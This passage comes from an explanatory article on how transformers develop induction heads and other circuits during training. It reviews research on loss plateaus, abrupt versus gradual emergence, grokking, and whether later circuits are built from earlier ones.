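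The proof about timing also assumes that only the three important numbers change, and that they change continuously rather than in steps. It assumes that the inputs are orthonormal, meaning that the items, labels and position markers are vectors of length one at right angles to one another. This keeps them from being confused, but each vector needs at least 2N numbers. The proof also assumes that the repeated item is always the last one in the list. The position markers are random, so the network can't succeed by memorising a position and still needs the full mechanism.

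Muşat and colleagues treat zero initialisation as an approximation to small random weights, which also produce roughly the even attention that starts the process. But large random weights could give some parts a head start or point them in the wrong direction, which might change the order of learning.

To check their conclusions, they trained an ordinary two-layer transformer, with random initial weights and the usual loss, on lists of eight pairs. Its final weights showed the same three patterns, which suggests that the simplifications did not create the mechanism. They also measured how the waiting time grows with the list's length and found the predicted square law. But they used the simplified network for this measurement, with only three numbers free to change, so the result confirms the calculation but does not show that ordinary transformers follow the same law.

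### Earlier proofs trained the parts in stages

Other researchers had already proved that gradient descent can produce an induction head, but only for networks trained in separate stages. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues generated text from the letter statistics of Shakespeare's works, except after certain trigger characters. The character that followed a trigger stayed the same within a sequence but changed at random between sequences, so a network could predict it only by looking back at earlier text in the sequence.

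A two-layer transformer predicted these characters with more than 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers were always the same, and 95 per cent when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55 per cent. Bietti and colleagues tracked the weights of a simplified two-layer network during training. The network first learned the general statistics of the text, then built the induction head, starting at the output and working down. As in the later work, evenly spread attention gave the output enough information to start learning.

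Their experiments thus showed the same order as Muşat and colleagues' proof, but their own proof assumed it. They took three steps of gradient descent and changed a different table of weights in each: the output, then the keys in layer 2, then the keys in layer 1. They kept several other tables fixed at random values. The proof shows that each part receives a usable signal once the parts after it in the network are in place. Muşat and colleagues added a proof that the parts develop in this order when all of them can change at once.

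*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) focuses on how layer 1 finds the right position. In its task, each token depends on one particular earlier token, and the network has to learn which one. If every token depends on the one just before it, the solution is an induction head that averages over the tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token, instead of copying from one place.

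They proved that the gradient for layer 1 measures mutual information, which is how much one token reveals about another. Suppose that each token directly influences only the next one. Information can be lost at each step but not added, so a token reveals more about its immediate neighbour than about tokens further along. The layer 1 gradient is therefore strongest for attention to the previous token, and training produces a previous-token head.

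The theorem of Nichani and colleagues covers many patterns of dependence besides the simple chain. It also guarantees that the loss comes close to its minimum, which goes further than Bietti and colleagues' analysis of three steps. But as Muşat and colleagues point out, the theorem also relies on a staged procedure, so it doesn't show how the parts would interact during ordinary training or how long the plateau would last.

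### One plateau or several?

The product model has one saddle point and one plateau. A larger network may pass near several saddle points in turn, and its loss then alternates between flat stretches and steep falls. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes it as a feature of networks that start with small weights, and says these networks appear to become more complex as they move from one saddle point to the next.

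Mathematicians have proved that this happens in networks without non-linear steps, and in two-layer networks trained on particular kinds of data. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, nobody has proved it for the whole course of training in deeper networks. The results for transformers are narrower still. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) notes that they assume initial weights that shrink towards zero and attention tables with non-zero entries only along the diagonal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the connection between saddle points and the specialisation of attention heads as not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

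## Is the change abrupt in large language models too?

Most of the plateaus described so far came from two-layer networks trained on artificial tasks. Language models trained on ordinary text learn many things at once, and their total loss mostly falls smoothly. Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic claimed that induction heads still appear suddenly in such models.

### The bump in the loss curve

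Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. The small ones had one to six layers, and the six full-scale models had 13 million to 13 billion weights. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower each model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, as Yin and Steinhardt later did.

At first the difference was less than 0.15. It grew to about 0.4 between roughly the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens, then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. The loss curve also had a small bump then, the only time in training when the fall in the loss sped up instead of slowing down.

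One-layer models had no bump and no induction heads, and they gained little in-context learning. As a test, the researchers let each attention head mix the previous token's key into the current one, which performs the function of a previous-token head within a single layer. With this design, one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

The average also hid that some predictions improved while others got worse. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, models became much better during the window at completing the name "Dursleys", which had already occurred several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

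Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with other layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

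These grades cover what induction heads do, but the evidence that the heads appear suddenly is also weaker for large models. The researchers saved 200 snapshots of each small model and only 14 or 15 of each full-scale one, mostly at doubling intervals. In the four smaller full-scale models, the snapshots nearest the window come at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside it. They also trained each model only once.

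### When the window opens

Later accounts, including *Understanding AI from the Inside*, repeat the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, show that the window's position depends on the training setup. They trained models with 50 to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text and saved 30 snapshots of each. They also examined models with up to 7 billion weights from Pythia, an open family with published snapshots.

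If each update uses B sequences of C tokens, induction heads begin to form after about

N = 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

tokens. The size of the model made no significant difference. The formula's predictions correlated closely with the observed dates (r = 0.986). Pythia uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, which gives about 0.8 billion tokens. For Olsson and colleagues' small models, the formula gives about 0.4 billion, although they saw the phase change begin at about 1 billion, so it may not carry over exactly to other designs.

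By this formula, induction heads form after fewer updates when sequences are longer, but in Muşat and colleagues' simplified network, longer lists delayed them. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the right token is harder to find in longer stretches of ordinary text, but that the additional repetition and greater number of tokens per update outweigh this difficulty.

They also varied how much of the training text contained repeated pairs of tokens, with B and C fixed. With fewer repeats, induction heads began to form at about the same time but strengthened more gradually. How abruptly an induction head forms therefore depends partly on how often copying helps predict the next token in the training text. Induction heads did not form with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer.

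### Three models with a billion weights

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared three open models. The study is more useful for comparing datasets and designs than for its scale. Olsson and colleagues had already studied models with up to 13 billion weights, although Xu presents the study as a step up from models of at most 100 million. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Pythia was trained on the Pile dataset and OLMo on DCLM. OLMoE was also trained on DCLM, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token.

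Xu tested about ten snapshots of each model on 2,000 artificial texts. Each text contained a random token A followed by another random token B, and ended with A again. Xu counted a head as an induction head if, from the second A, it attended to B at least 50 times as much as to other positions on average. Xu also counted attention sinks, heads that attend mainly to the first token regardless of the text.

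| Model | Data and design | At least three induction heads | At least half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | The Pile, dense | About 6 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM, dense | 23 billion tokens | 264 billion tokens |
| OLMoE | DCLM, mixture of experts | 20 billion tokens | 419 billion tokens |

By the dates in the third column, the induction circuit had reached its final size of three to six heads. In the two models trained on DCLM, attention sinks took 10 to 20 times as long to spread to half the heads. Xu concludes that these are separate transitions. In Pythia, a tenth of all heads were already sinks in the first snapshot with three induction heads, so we can't tell from the snapshots which began first.

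The induction heads could have formed earlier than the dates given. Xu used no Pythia snapshots between 1.1 billion and 6 billion tokens, and OLMoE's developers published none from before 20 billion. Elsewhere in the preprint, Xu reports a strong induction head in Pythia at about 2 billion tokens, and one of OLMo's final induction heads also at 2 billion. The gap between 6 billion and 20 billion is therefore weak evidence that the dataset affects the timing, also because each model comes from a single training run.

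Xu also concludes that data and architecture affect how sharp a transition is. In OLMo, the share of heads that were attention sinks jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between neighbouring snapshots, while in Pythia and OLMoE it rose gradually. However, this evidence concerns attention sinks, and the snapshots are too sparse to show how sharply the induction circuit formed. The jump in OLMo could have taken up to 147 billion tokens, nearly 60 times the window Olsson and colleagues reported.

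Individual heads changed both before and after the circuit appeared. By 0.5 billion training tokens, the output of Pythia's strongest induction head had become much more varied, but the head did not yet favour the right position. It favoured that position by a factor of about 4 at 1.1 billion tokens and about 170 at 6.3 billion.

Later in training, other heads took over part of the work. Xu compared the first induction heads in each model with the final ones and found that only about a third of the combined set were in both groups. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE lost almost all of their induction pattern, and one of them began attending to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing that head at the end of training still lowered accuracy on the copying test by 3.1 percentage points, a large loss when the full model scored only 4 to 5 per cent. Removing random heads from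 the same layer lowered accuracy less. A head can therefore stop looking like an induction head and still contribute to induction.

### Features form at different speeds

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked features, which are smaller units than heads and represent concepts, in Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they analysed one middle layer across 32 snapshots using a single shared set of features, so that they could recognise the same feature in different snapshots and measure its strength in each.

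Most of the features that emerged during training began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Until then, the models had mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Some features reached full strength abruptly and others gradually.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly at steps 10,000 to 100,000. This order fits the fact that induction heads depend on previous-token heads. But step 10,000 is about 21 billion tokens into training, long after induction heads appeared in Xu's study of Pythia 1B. The two studies used different models and measured different things. A head may learn to copy random tokens well before the model forms separate features for particular kinds of repetition, but Ge and colleagues did not test this.

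Their evidence comes only from Pythia, whose developers published snapshots at steps 512 and 1,000 but none in between. The apparent turning point at step 1,000 could therefore have come several hundred steps earlier.

In *How a model got its weights*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott describes a similar turning point for ambiguous words. "Lamb" means something different in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and Pythia models began to represent such differences at about step 1,000. At the same time, two heads in one layer of the smallest model began attending to the word that settles the meaning. When Trott and a colleague removed heads of this kind at each training snapshot, the models got worse at telling the meanings apart once they could do so, but removing the heads earlier had no effect. The effect was weaker in larger models, which had more redundant heads.

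### How a smooth loss can hide sudden changes

The total loss is an average over many tokens, so it can fall smoothly even when a model learns individual skills suddenly, because the sudden drops come at different times. For example, if a model learns 100 skills, each suddenly, at evenly spaced points in training, and each one lowers the total loss by 0.01, the loss falls by 1 along what looks like a straight line.

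In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such hidden drops. They trained a transformer with 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on each digit of the answers every 20 steps. When they grouped the digits by the shape of their loss curves, the groups largely matched the digits' positions in the answer and did not separate out the digits that required carrying a one.

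They then split each change in the loss into contributions from movement in different directions in the weights, and grouped the digits again for each direction. In the purest group, 97 per cent of the digits involved a carry, compared with 51 per cent when they used the undivided loss. More than a third of the groups changed suddenly after the average loss had flattened out. The researchers also found sudden changes hidden in this way in a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, some of them involving particular grammatical constructions.

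Both models were small. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the directions by how sharply the loss curved along them, and a direction can involve weights throughout the network. A sudden change along one direction therefore does not show that any particular attention head changed suddenly.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives an earlier example from BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words. The researchers trained one version while suppressing the attention pattern that normally reflects grammar. It learned to use long stretches of context and then shorter ones in a series of sudden improvements, but its loss on ordinary text remained smooth.

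A sudden change can also be invisible in the loss curve because the skill is rarely needed. If one token in 10,000 requires a certain kind of arithmetic, and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 4.6 to 0.1, the average loss falls by only 0.00045. Olsson and colleagues make the same point about arithmetic, and conclude that a change that leaves a visible bump must affect a great many predictions.

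### How a score can jump while the model improves smoothly

Some tests give no credit for a partly correct answer, which can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose that a problem takes ten steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that mistakes are independent. It solves the whole problem with probability p^10:

| Accuracy on each step, p | Accuracy on the whole problem, p^10 |
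|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The test score hardly changes as p rises from 0.50 to 0.70, then climbs from 0.35 to 0.90 as p increases by only another 0.09. Someone who saw only the test score might think the model had suddenly learned to solve such problems.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. They found that many of the jumps disappeared when the measure gave partial credit. The same arithmetic applies to snapshots of a single model in training.

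However, all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the sudden rise of induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues measured how well a model with 125 million weights continued repeated sequences. They used accuracy, which counts only the model's first choice, and the average rank of the right token among the 50,257 in the vocabulary. A model that moves the right token from last place to second has improved a lot, but its accuracy is still zero. Two other measures tracked the heads' attention and their effect on the output.

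All four measures changed abruptly at about the same time, with accuracy slightly behind the others. Scoring only the first choice therefore explains the short delay but not the abruptness. Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning also gives partial credit, because it is a difference between two losses. The argument about metrics is stronger for tests that require many correct steps in a row.

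### What "abrupt" can describe

The total loss of a language model usually doesn't change abruptly. The exceptions are the small bump and an abrupt slowdown in improvement, which *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports typically occurs early in training.

"Abrupt" better describes how the ability to continue repeated text appears, at least in the small models that researchers have checked often during training. In models with billions of weights, the ability also appears early, but the published training snapshots are usually too far apart to show how abruptly.

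The components develop in different ways. Some features form quickly and others slowly. An induction head can start changing before it performs any induction, and other heads may later take over that function.

Even the change that Olsson and colleagues saw is abrupt only in comparison with the rest of training. It happened within a window of 2.5 billion tokens, or 1 to 2 per cent of a large model's training run. Their smaller models processed about a million tokens per update, and at that rate the window contained about 2,400 updates, each of which changed the weights only slightly.

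## Do networks build later circuits out of earlier ones?

Some of the induction heads that Xu followed lost their induction pattern later in training and began attending elsewhere. Evolution turned a flagellum into a syringe through a comparable change of use, so training may also build later circuits from earlier ones. The order in which two circuits appear can't settle this, because the simpler one usually forms first whether or not the other needs it. Three tests are more informative:

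1. **Use.** Did the earlier component lower the loss before the later circuit existed?
2. **Blocking.** If researchers stop the earlier component from forming, does the later circuit form late or not at all?
3. **Fate.** Does the later circuit go on using the earlier component? If it does, training has co-opted the component. If the network can lose the component without harm, it may have been scaffolding.

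Researchers can often tell from saved snapshots of a network whether a later circuit uses an earlier one, and what happens to the earlier one afterward. To test whether blocking the earlier circuit keeps the later one from forming, they have to train the network again with one thing changed. Biologists can hardly ever run the equivalent experiment on an ancient organism, and researchers have run it on networks for only a few pairs of circuits.

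### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt looked for function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt demonstrates. They shuffled the answers in the prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

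They followed these scores, along with induction scores, through eight snapshots of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many heads that ended up as strong function-vector heads had at first scored about as high on induction as the dedicated induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

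Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. The first is that induction is a stepping stone to a better mechanism, which then replaces it in the same head. This doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. The second is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, and that their induction scores fall because their attention now serves several purposes. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage, which is hard to explain if the heads' importance comes from the combination.

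Induction heads pass the test of use, since copying lowers the loss by itself. It is less clear what happens to them later in training. A head is a place in the network, and training could rewrite all its weights, so that the new mechanism shared only a location with the old one. The finished models contain some evidence of a closer connection. In most of the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt examined, the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, although in seven of the 12 the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score did not overlap at all with the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. Yin and Steinhardt did not run the blocking test.

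### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a version of that test in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a model with a billion weights in the same way as Pythia, but left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted. If a text contains "kettle moon" twice, the second "moon" is left out, so copying it does not lower the loss. This removed 31.7 per cent of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss, though the model still read them as context.

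| Measure | Ordinary training | Copyable tokens left out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in continuing repeated random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads whose induction score ever passed 80 per cent | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy on 34 tasks that call for a new answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The 34 tasks included naming a country's capital after seeing other countries with theirs. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples by chance, so a model can score by copying it. When Şahin and colleagues ruled out such copying, the model that had not learned to copy well did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two models clearly differed. Both models began to learn the tasks at about the same time. Function-vector heads still formed in the model that copied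 poorly, and it still relied on them.

A third model shows that the cause was which tokens were left out, not how many. Şahin and colleagues left out the same number of tokens at random, and after 5,000 steps this model continued repeated sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, almost the same as after ordinary training.

These results count against the idea that function-vector heads need the usual sudden formation of induction heads. They don't rule out that induction heads help in a weaker way, because the intervention reduced copying without abolishing it. By the end of training, the model was still about a third as accurate as the ordinary one at continuing random sequences. Many heads also kept some ability to find the right position. Of the ten with the highest induction scores, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to. These six matched without copying, so function-vector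 heads might still have developed from heads that match.

Training also stopped at step 19,900, soon after function-vector heads normally appear and long before they reach full strength, so a longer run could still reveal a harmful effect. The main comparison uses one run of each kind, although two more runs and a model with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

Şahin and colleagues also explain why induction heads seemed to be the source of in-context learning in general. Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares the 50th and 500th tokens, jumped early in the ordinary model's training. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the measure only from tokens that copying could not predict, the jump disappeared, and the model that had not been rewarded for copying did at least as well. So the jump mainly shows that a model has learned to copy.

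The experiment suggests that the previous-token head may be another stepping stone. Knowing the previous token is useful for more than induction, such as assembling a word split into several tokens, so a network could learn a previous-token head for one purpose and have it available for another. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing such a head, from a snapshot at step 5,000, and inserted it into a network whose weights were still random. Without any training, the highest induction score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some of the heads that responded most were also among the strongest matching heads at the end of ordinary training.

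This would be co-option in the biologists' sense, like the cat's tongue, and it would help explain how the first part of an induction circuit can form before the rest. But the evidence is incomplete. An increase of 0.046 is small, and nobody has trained a language model in which previous-token heads are useful only for induction to see whether the circuit forms later.

### Three circuits in a row

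In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that formed three distinct circuits in succession during training. Each input sequence contained four labelled items followed by an unlabelled fifth. The labels followed one of three tasks, each of which labelled the 64 kinds of item differently. The fifth item was not among the four examples, so the network could not copy its label. It had to infer the task from the examples and recall the fifth item's label under that task.

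The network had two attention layers with one head each, and its accuracy rose in three steps:

| Stage | Layer 1 attends mainly to | Layer 2 attends mainly to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The queried item | The queried item | 30–40% |
| 2 | The labels | The queried item | About 75% |
| 3 | The item before each label | The labels | 100% |

In stage 1 the network ignores the examples and guesses among the item's three possible labels, which it has memorized. In stage 2 it also uses the labels in the examples, but not which item each belongs to. In stage 3 the first layer joins each label to its item, much as a previous-token head does, and the network can identify the task.

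The gain in stage 2 comes from elimination. Suppose that there are only two tasks, that a queried item has label 5 under one and label 9 under the other, and that no two items share a label. If label 9 appears in the examples, it belongs to another item, so the answer must be 5. With K kinds of item and four examples, the rejected label appears with probability 4/(K − 1). The network guesses correctly half the time when it does not appear, so its accuracy is

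4/(K − 1) + ½ · (1 − 4/(K − 1)) = ½ + 2/(K − 1).

The formula gives an accuracy of 79 per cent for 8 kinds of item, 63 per cent for 16 and 56 per cent for 32. The trained networks came very close to these values when Minegishi and colleagues allowed only the attention patterns of stage 2. Both early circuits are therefore useful, but the second becomes less so as the number of kinds grows. With 256 kinds, it would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point over guessing.

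Some of the changes Minegishi and colleagues made to the data had a similar effect to blocking the early circuits, though they blocked neither directly. With 128 or 256 kinds of item, accuracy went straight from the first level to the third. When items of the same kind varied more, the network skipped stage 2, and with the largest variation it skipped stage 1 as well. Greater variation makes it harder to memorise which label goes with which item, so the early circuits are less useful. The last circuit still formed, which suggests that it did not depend on them.

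This evidence is weaker than evidence from a direct block, because changing the data also changes the task that the last circuit has to perform. Also, when stage 2 adds almost nothing to accuracy, its circuit could appear for a while without producing a visible step. Minegishi and colleagues found this in a network with two heads per layer. The network's accuracy rose smoothly, but around step 30,000 one head showed the attention pattern of stage 2.

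It is also unclear how much the last circuit inherits from earlier ones. Layer 1 stops attending to the labels and layer 2 starts attending in a similar pattern, so the attention is largely new. The network still has to store each item's label under every task, and it may keep what it memorised in stage 1, but the experiments did not test this. In the network with two heads per layer, one head specialised in the first circuit while the other developed the last, so an early circuit can remain alongside a later one without turning into it.

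### Two strategies that share a layer

The clearest case of reuse comes from a variation on the task with handwritten characters, described in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025). Labels no longer changed at random. Each of 12,800 kinds of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either look up the label in the sequence or remember it.

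The network first learned to look labels up with an induction circuit. Later it changed to a hybrid strategy, in which it had memorized the character's label but could use it only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence. To find out which strategy determined the network's answers, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the sequence. A network that looks labels up then gives the swapped label, while one that uses the hybrid strategy gives the memorized label. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and the balance moved from lookup to the hybrid strategy.

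The researchers located the change by combining layers from different points in training. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier snapshots, each snapshot after the initial plateau behaved almost exactly as it originally had. This included snapshots from the period when the network looked labels up. When they kept the first layer from one snapshot and took the second from later ones, the behaviour stayed as it was in that snapshot. The first layer therefore accounts for the switch. Its heads had attended from each label to the character before it, but they began attending from each label to itself. The second layer still matched the queried character to whatever the first layer had stored at each label and copied the label it found.

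So the second layer of the induction circuit passes the test of fate as a co-opted part. But the network could learn the hybrid strategy without forming the induction circuit first. It still learned the strategy when Singh and colleagues stopped the first-layer heads from attending to the previous position, which disables looking up. It also learned the strategy from sequences in which looking up didn't help, and even a one-layer network could learn it.

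The help seems to have gone in the other direction. Singh and colleagues trained networks on sequences that only looking up could solve, and gave some of them a ready-made second layer that could not change:

| Second layer | Does the network learn to look labels up? |
|---|---|
| Random at first, free to learn | Only very slowly, after a long plateau |
| From the end of the standard run | Quickly |
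| From a run that learned only the hybrid strategy, after 9.8 to 31.5 million sequences | Yes |
| From the same run, earlier or later | No |

A second layer that had never been part of an induction circuit could thus work in one, provided that it was neither too undeveloped nor too specialised. The product model explains why, because its third part develops without a plateau if the other two already work. Singh and colleagues describe the two strategies with a similar model, in which looking up is the product a · b · c and the hybrid strategy is d · b · c. The shared parts b and c represent the second layer, while a and d represent competing uses of the first. Progress on either strategy improves b and c. In their simulation, a contains 20 numbers and d contains 160, so a develops faster and looking up appears first. Its development is also sped up by the improvements to b and c that come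 from progress on the hybrid strategy.

The blocking experiments show that the hybrid strategy could do without induction, and that induction benefited from the hybrid strategy. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from their order of appearance that induction was a stepping stone to the hybrid strategy. The two strategies also compete. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, the network no longer learned to look labels up, even from sequences where both strategies worked. In ordinary training, the hybrid strategy eventually displaced induction.

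### Has anyone found a scaffold?

In the network that Singh and colleagues studied in 2024, where labels changed at random, the direct connection between the first layer and the output may have been scaffolding. They found that cutting this connection raised the loss in snapshots saved before the phase change, but hardly at all in snapshots from the end of training. The first-layer heads at first helped with predictions directly, perhaps through simple associations between tokens, and later contributed only through the second layer.

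The network lost one use for these heads but still needed them, because the induction heads depend on their output. This is closer to a change of function than to the removal of a scaffold. There is also no evidence that the early use was needed for the induction circuit to form. To test this, researchers would have to cut the direct connection from the start of training and see whether the circuit forms later than usual. Singh and colleagues saw slow learning when they clamped every first-layer head, but this does not settle the question, because the clamp probably hindered copying too. In the simplified network of Muşat and colleagues, the induction head formed without help from any such early use.

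Grokking is a better-known candidate. A network groks when it gets its training examples right early on but becomes able to solve new examples only much later, often abruptly. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible sums. The network first memorised these sums but ended up with a general method that represents each number as a set of rotations at only a few frequencies.

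Because they knew which frequencies the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues could measure the two solutions separately. They removed those frequencies from the outputs of earlier snapshots to see how well the network did by memory alone, and removed everything else to see how far the general method had developed. Training went through three stages:

1. **Memorising**, up to about epoch 1,400, where an epoch is one pass through the training sums. The loss on the training sums fell, and the general method played no part.
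2. **Building the general method**, up to about epoch 9,400. It improved steadily while the network still did badly on new sums.
3. **Clearing up**, up to about epoch 14,000. The network lost its memorised answers, and its performance on new sums improved sharply.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushed the network to remove the memorised answers. Once the general method worked, the weights storing those answers added to the penalty without improving predictions.

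Memorising was useful because it lowered the training loss, and the network lost nothing by giving it up. But the general method does not seem to have depended on memorising, since networks that see enough of the possible sums learn the general method without a long period of memorising first. The memorised answers were more like a rival solution that was quicker to learn than a support like the wall beneath Cairns-Smith's arch.

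The strongest candidate for a later circuit built out of earlier ones comes from image classifiers. Saphra's example suggested that networks do better without neurons that respond to one class of picture, such as cats. *On the Special Role of Class-Selective Neurons in Early Training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) found that, in networks trained on a large collection of photographs, these neurons appeared within the first few epochs and then mostly receded. Removing them early in training did harm. A penalty that discouraged them from the beginning made the network train badly, whereas the same kind of penalty applied later had little effect on its final accuracy.

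These neurons therefore pass all three tests for scaffolding. However, penalizing many neurons may disrupt early learning in ways unrelated to their preference for one class, which could also explain the blocking result. That result also concerns a general property of neurons, and nobody has identified a particular later circuit that these neurons helped build.

### When an early solution gets in the way

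An early solution can also delay a later one. Ezra Edelman and colleagues showed this in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) by training transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The probabilities differed between sequences, so a transformer had to estimate them from the sequence itself. The best method is to look at what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, which takes a form of induction head. A simpler method is to count how often each symbol has occurred, ignoring order. The networks learned the simpler method first, used it for a while, then switched quickly to the better one.

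A small example shows how much the simple method can achieve. Suppose that a sequence contains two symbols, that A follows A with probability 0.9, and that A follows B with probability 0.4. In the long run 80 per cent of the symbols are A. The average loss is then:

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Give both symbols equal probability | 0.69 |
| Use the frequency of each symbol | 0.50 |
| Use what usually follows the current symbol | 0.39 |

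Counting symbols brings nearly two thirds of the possible gain, so a network that has learned to count has less left to gain from the induction head.

Edelman and colleagues then blocked the simple method by choosing the probabilities so that every symbol was equally common in the long run, which makes counting useless. The networks learned the better method sooner. If the simple method, which lowered the loss, had been a stepping stone to the better one, we would expect removing it to slow learning. As in Minegishi and colleagues' experiments, changing the data also changed the final task, which may explain some of the speedup.

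*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, by Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues, reports experiments on BERT in which a single component was both necessary and obstructive. In ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads abruptly specialise, at about step 20,000, in linking grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The model's performance on grammar tests jumps at about step 30,000. When the researchers penalised this attention pattern throughout training, the model never reached its normal grammatical ability.

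That result shows that the ability depends on the pattern, but not that the pattern was a stepping stone. Under a permanent penalty, the finished model also lacks the pattern, so it may fail because it needs these heads to work, not because it needed them to learn. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty after about 3,000 steps, and the model ended up better than one trained without it. They conclude that the pattern competes with other useful ways of predicting words, and that holding it back briefly gives the model more chance to develop them.

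Whether an early solution helps or hinders a later one may depend on what they share. In Singh and colleagues' 2025 experiments, induction and a hybrid strategy used the same second layer, so progress on one was also progress on the other. In Edelman and colleagues' task, the simple method left much less to gain from learning the better one. But sharing does not guarantee help, because the second layer in Singh and colleagues' experiments eventually became so specialised for the hybrid strategy that it no longer supported induction.

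### Does a finished network need its history?

Saphra compares researchers to creationists when they explain a network's structure only by what it does at the end of training. She argues that they will invent purposes for leftover structures and overlook features that exist because something else once depended on them.

Several of these cases support her. The function-vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's finished models have unusually high induction scores, which would be puzzling if we didn't know that many of them used to be induction heads. Minegishi and colleagues found signs of the last of their three circuits in GPT-2 XL, a finished 48-layer language model, but could not tell whether the other two had come before it. The network with the hybrid strategy uses two layers for something that one layer can do, and its training record shows that the second layer had also been used for another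 strategy.

Someone who analyzes a network's final weights can reply that these histories explain why the network has a certain structure, not what the structure does. Reading an induction head's weights and testing the result by ablation is enough to find out what it computes. The analyst can also point out that studying the history often requires knowing the outcome. Nanda and colleagues could follow the general method through training only because they had first worked it out from the finished network and knew which frequencies to look for.

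Training snapshots can also be misleading. Judging from them, function-vector heads seemed to need induction heads, until Şahin and colleagues trained a model that formed function-vector heads with few induction heads. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the snapshots didn't reveal that looking labels up depended on a strategy that had barely appeared. A component that looks like a leftover from an earlier stage may also have another explanation. The run that learned only the hybrid strategy still produced a second layer that could do induction, although it had never used the layer for that.

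This reply works best for questions about a fixed set of weights and is weaker for predictions about further training. Someone who examined Singh and colleagues' network while it was looking up labels could have correctly described a working induction circuit, but that description would not have shown that the first layer was about to take on a different role.

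## What happens when no part helps by itself?

In most cases so far, something useful existed before the finished mechanism did. The ancestors of the bacterial syringe probably exported proteins before they could inject them into other cells, and Minegishi and colleagues' network gained accuracy from each of its early circuits. It is harder to explain how an organism acquires two changes when neither is useful alone. For example, a new function in a signalling pathway may need one mutation in the gene for the signalling molecule and another in the gene for its receptor (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009, *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*).

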